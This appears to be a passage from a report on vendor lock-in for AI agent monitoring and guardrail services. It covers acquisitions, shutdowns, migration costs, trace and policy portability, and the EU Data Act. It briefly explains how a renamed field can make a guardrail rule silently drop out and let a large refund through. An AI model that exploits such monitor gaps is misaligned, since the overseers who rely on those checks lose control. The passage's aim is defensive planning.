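Some changes after an acquisition may help customers. Check Point's 2026 data sheet is clearer than Lakera's earlier privacy notice about whether the vendor trains on personal data. A small supplier may also become more stable under a larger owner. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI bought it, and its founders expected the deal to bring more resources and access to research on the models.

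Open-source code gives customers some protection when a vendor is acquired, because they can keep running the version they already have. Protect AI published LLM Guard, one of the open tools that Palit and Woods tested, and Invariant published the policy analyser in which Liao reproduced a fault. A new owner can still stop maintaining the code or put new features only in a paid product.

These purchases show that a customer's supplier can change owners at short notice. Showing that customers suffered, or that any wanted to leave and couldn't, would take further evidence, such as renewal prices before and after each deal and records of customers who tried to switch vendors.

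### Hosted services that closed

Humanloop and WhyLabs provide stronger evidence of disruption, because both companies told customers when their hosted services would end.

Humanloop helped companies manage and evaluate AI applications. A customer posting on the forum Hacker News as BillinghamJ (2025), in *Tell HN*, shared an email from Humanloop on 17 July 2025. The email gave 8 September, 53 days later, as the last day for the website and programming interface, and did not name a buyer.

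Humanloop (2025) announced on 13 August that it was joining Anthropic. It had stopped billing on 30 July and offered partial refunds on annual subscriptions. It provided a guide to exporting data and warned that anything left after 8 September would be permanently inaccessible.

Humanloop called its deal with Anthropic an acquisition, but Bowden (2025) reports in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* that Anthropic hired the founders and several staff without buying the company's assets or intellectual property. This matters to customers because a company that wants only the staff, unlike one that buys the product, has no reason to keep the product running.

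WhyLabs says it released its platform as open source on 23 January 2025 and kept the hosted service running for existing customers until 9 March, 45 days later. In its notice, WhyLabs offered data exports only to enterprise customers with an active subscription. Cankurt and the PeerSpot reviewer both say that Apple bought the company, but the notice doesn't name a buyer.

Customers could run the released code themselves but had to take over its maintenance, because WhyLabs did not plan to act on bug reports, add features or accept outside contributions. Some dashboards also needed a separate licence for Highcharts, a commercial charting library.

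The two notices show how little time a customer may get, but not how many customers lost data or paid for a rushed move. The example company's agents make a million calls a month, so six months of decision records come to six million. If the vendor's export interface returned 100 records per request and allowed one request a second, copying them would take about 17 hours. The company could easily do this within 45 days if someone read the emailed notice in time.

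### A model developer that owns the tester

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a question about Promptfoo's independence, because Promptfoo tests models from both OpenAI and OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents.

TinyFish, which publishes an AI newsletter, argues that developers trusted Promptfoo because no model company owned it: "That neutrality was the product." It notes that the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default to grade attack tests, and that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform. Anyone may copy the code and develop it independently, but TinyFish doubts that a copy could easily attract the project's 248 contributors and its corporate users.

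Webster and D'Angelo say that Promptfoo will remain open source and keep supporting many providers and models. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project. An April 2026 copy of the code repository shows that Promptfoo was part of OpenAI and still had its permissive MIT licence.

OpenAI's later conduct gives the reply some support. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its hosted testing product, and recommended Promptfoo to its users. Promptfoo is more portable than Evals because it runs on a customer's machine and lets the customer choose the model provider. But OpenAI did this only three months after the purchase was announced, and the incentive that worries TinyFish would act over years.

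The open code settles only part of the dispute. Suppose the example company uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's for its refund agent. Its engineers can read the code to see which attacks the tool tries, but they can't inspect the OpenAI model that grades the answers. Staff could grade 100 answers from each model by hand, which would take about seven hours at two minutes per answer. If the automatic grader is more lenient than the staff with OpenAI's model but not with the competitor's, the company should choose another grader.

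A testing tool may also find more faults in a developer's models if that developer owns the tool. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors find more when they have access to a model's internal workings, and a developer can give its own tool that access. A company that wants to compare suppliers still needs a tester that doesn't sell models itself.

### What ties a customer to a monitor

The Evals closure also shows what moving to another product involves. Under OpenAI's guide, users recreate each evaluation by hand in a Promptfoo configuration file, even though both products use the same basic parts (test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria). OpenAI warns that similarity scores may not match between the two systems, and advises users to validate any grader they rebuild, especially one that relies on a language model. OpenAI recommended this move and already owned Promptfoo, so a move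 between competitors is unlikely to be easier.

For a monitor, the work has several parts.

| Part | What the customer has to do | What reduces the work |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Replace the vendor's code in each framework and test every tool again | A small interface of the customer's own between the agents and the vendor |
| Rules in the vendor's language | Rewrite them | Written descriptions and test cases for each rule |
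| Tuned thresholds | Find new ones, because scores from two products aren't comparable | A private test set |
| Stored traces and decision records | Export them and keep them readable | Regular exports in a common format |
| Staff routines | Retrain reviewers and rewrite the outage drill | Instructions that don't depend on one dashboard |
| Bundled contracts | Give up a discount, or wait for the term to end | A separate price and end date for the monitor |

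After the recent purchases, bundling can make it more expensive to change monitors, because Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and F5 all sell many other security products. Suppose the example company spends $200,000 a year on firewalls before a 10% discount for buying the monitor too. If it switches to a better monitor at the same price, it loses the discount and pays $20,000 a year more for its firewalls.

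### An illustrative move

Suppose the company allows five engineer-days for each of its two adapters and half a day for each of its 40 rules. The adapters take 10 days and the rules 20, for a total of 30 engineer-days. Although the new vendor supplies the adapters, each one takes five days because the engineers also have to set a failure rule for each tool, run the marker tests and rehearse an outage.

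The company should also pay both vendors for a month, during which the old monitor can still block calls and the new one only logs what it would have done. If the two disagree on 0.5% of a million calls, staff could review a random 300 of those 5,000 calls in 25 hours, at five minutes each. They could also run the private test set during that month.

Assuming $800 per engineer-day and $3,000 a month for the monitor, the move costs $27,000, made up of $24,000 in labour and $3,000 for one extra month's subscription. This excludes the reviewers' time, training and any lost discount. A new vendor that charged a quarter less would save the company $750 a month, so it would take three years to recover the cost. Many companies would stay for that reason, and they would be locked in even if their contracts allowed them to leave.

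The 30 working days of work would take one engineer six weeks, or 42 calendar days. Under WhyLabs' 45-day notice, that would leave three days to choose a new vendor, review its data handling and sign a contract. Two engineers could finish in three weeks, if the company could spare them.

A monitor that works across frameworks also reduces lock-in to the agent framework. If the company wrote its 40 rules inside LangChain, moving the refund agent to a different framework would mean rewriting all of them, which takes 20 days at the same rate. With the rules in an outside monitor, the move needs only a new adapter, which takes five days. Changing monitors then takes more work, so this arrangement is worthwhile for a company that expects its teams to change frameworks more often than it changes monitoring vendors.

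### Moving traces with OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry, a telemetry standard, could make stored traces easier to move. It has a protocol for sending records between systems and a set of "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for the fields. The protocol is already useful for moving agent traces, but the field names for generative AI are still changing.

According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions cover model requests, token counts (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), agent steps, tool executions and MCP calls. With these names, two products can both recognise that the refund agent ran `issue_refund` and how long it took. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports such records, but he expects the conventions only to reduce translation work, not remove it.

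OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had "Development" status in April 2026. The project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository and no longer maintains the old page, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang found that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

Field names can change in the meantime. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name will find nothing in traces that use the new one and give no error. OpenTelemetry asked developers of existing software to keep using the old version of the conventions by default and let users opt in to the new one. The company's two agents could therefore send different names for the same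 thing, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

Even a perfectly translated trace may lack details a reviewer wants. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional because that text can contain private data. If nobody has turned recording on, the trace may show that the agent called `issue_refund` but not that it paid $180.

Verdicts are harder to move between vendors than traces. OpenTelemetry's conventions include an event for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation, but as Wang notes, OpenTelemetry only carries the result and another program has to produce it. Microsoft already has code that attaches a guardrail's decision to an OpenTelemetry trace, along with the guardrail's name and the reason for the decision. The code records each risk it finds as an event called `microsoft.security.finding`, so another vendor would have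 to add support for Microsoft's format to its own software.

The new vendor could then show that an older monitor gave a refund a risk score of 0.95 and blocked it, but it couldn't reproduce the decision without the old monitor's rules and model. The conventions therefore preserve a company's history but don't give it a working policy in the new product.

### Moving rules with an open policy language

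A company could write its rules in a language that several products can run. Two well-known open ones are Rego, from the Open Policy Agent project, and Cedar, which AWS created and released as open source. In Cedar, the $200 refund limit looks roughly like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 };
```

If the old and new vendors both accept Cedar, an engineer can copy this rule instead of rewriting it. If 30 of the 40 rules are this simple and each takes an hour to copy and test, those 30 would take about four working days instead of 15. The other 10, at half a day each, would bring the total to about nine days.

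The rule still depends on the adapter. If the new vendor's adapter names the field `refund_amount` instead of `amount`, Cedar reports an error and leaves the rule out of its decision. If another rule generally permits refunds, a $5,000 refund then goes through. Cedar's tool for checking rules against a list of expected fields can catch this before the change goes live, but only if somebody keeps the list accurate. The company should repeat its marker tests even for rules it hasn't changed.

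Other rules need information that the language doesn't store. The limit of two refunds per address per day, for instance, still needs a separate counter. Cedar also can't detect a hidden instruction in a customer's message. That takes a detection model, which usually belongs to the vendor, so the customer loses access to it when changing vendor.

Open languages are therefore most useful for limits and permissions, which a company can state exactly, and are of little use for a product whose main value is detecting attacks.

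### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU Data Act is a law on access to data that also gives customers of cloud services a right to switch provider. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act’s Switching Framework* describes the main contract terms:

- The provider can require no more than two months' notice.
- It must then complete the switch within 30 days as a rule, while keeping the service running and helping the customer.
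- The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it.
- The contract must list the data and digital assets the customer can take, and any data the provider withholds to protect trade secrets.

Providers must also remove obstacles to separating one service from a bundle. The example company could probably take the rules it wrote in the vendor's console, but not the vendor's detection models.

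It is unclear whether the law covers a hosted monitor. It applies to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources and clearly include rented servers and storage. According to Mondaq's overview, coverage is less certain for complex business software, whose value comes from what the software does. The same uncertainty may apply to a monitor that returns verdicts. A buyer should ask the vendor to accept the switching terms in the contract instead of relying on the definition.

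Providers can currently charge customers for the direct costs of a switch, but from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for switching at all (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). The ban covers fees for transferring data out, but not ordinary service fees, data charges for using two providers in parallel or the customer's own migration costs. The $27,000 in the illustrative move is all for engineers' time and a second subscription, so the ban wouldn't reduce it.

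The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal also includes targeted exemptions from the switching rules for smaller providers and custom-made services. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Council's compromise text would limit these exemptions to contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, and the rules on switching fees would still apply to those contracts. The text would also make clear that providers can charge penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

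A June 2026 draft opinion from a European Parliament committee accepted the need to reduce the burden on small providers but warned that broad exemptions could weaken customers' right to move their data (European Parliament, 2026). Member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position can't become law unless Parliament agrees to the same text.

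Many monitoring vendors are small, so the exemption could affect customers with older contracts. It would matter much less to a company buying a monitor now.

The Data Act's notice and transition periods begin when a customer decides to switch, so they don't clearly help when a vendor closes. Humanloop and WhyLabs shut their services before the Act applied. A buyer worried about closure needs a separate contract term, such as six months' notice and a full export for every customer. DORA already requires banks to have stronger exit terms for critical services.

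### Self-hosting and building

A vendor cannot switch off software that the customer hosts itself, at least if the licence lets the customer keep using it. But the customer then has to maintain the software. If the example company spent two engineer-days a month on updates, backups and repairs, that would be 24 a year, almost as much work as changing vendor once. It would have to do this work every year, even if the vendor never closed.

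An old copy also becomes less useful over time. The WhyLabs code will still run, but new versions of agent frameworks may break its connections to them, and a detector that nobody updates may miss new attacks. Self-hosting therefore protects stored records and fixed rules better than it protects attack detection.

A company that builds its own monitor avoids the vendor altogether. Suppose building takes the same 30 days to connect the agents and write the rules, plus 40 days for a policy service, a log store and a screen for reviewers. Upkeep takes four days a month. With the earlier prices, and leaving out work that both choices require, such as testing verdicts, the costs are:

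| | First year | Each later year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $60,000 | $36,000 | $132,000 |
| Buy, with one change of vendor | – | – | $159,000 |
| Buy, with two changes of vendor | – | – | $186,000 |
| Build | $94,400 | $38,400 | $171,200 |

On these assumptions, buying is cheaper than building unless the company has to change vendor more than once in three years. The result depends heavily on upkeep. If the in-house system needed only two days of upkeep a month, building would cost $113,600 over three years, which is less than buying even with no change of vendor. A company can make a better estimate by checking how many days its engineers spent last year on repairs after framework updates.

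In-house rules can enforce a refund limit as well as any vendor can, but two engineers are unlikely to keep up with new ways of hiding instructions in a web page. The company could use an open detector such as PIGuard to catch these instructions, but it would then depend on the people who update it.

The company could also build part of the system and buy the rest. It could keep the 30 simple limits in its own code and leave the vendor 10 rules that depend on detecting attacks. Changing vendor later would then take 15 days instead of 30, with 10 days for the adapters and five for the rules. The refund limit would also keep working during the change and during any outage at either vendor.
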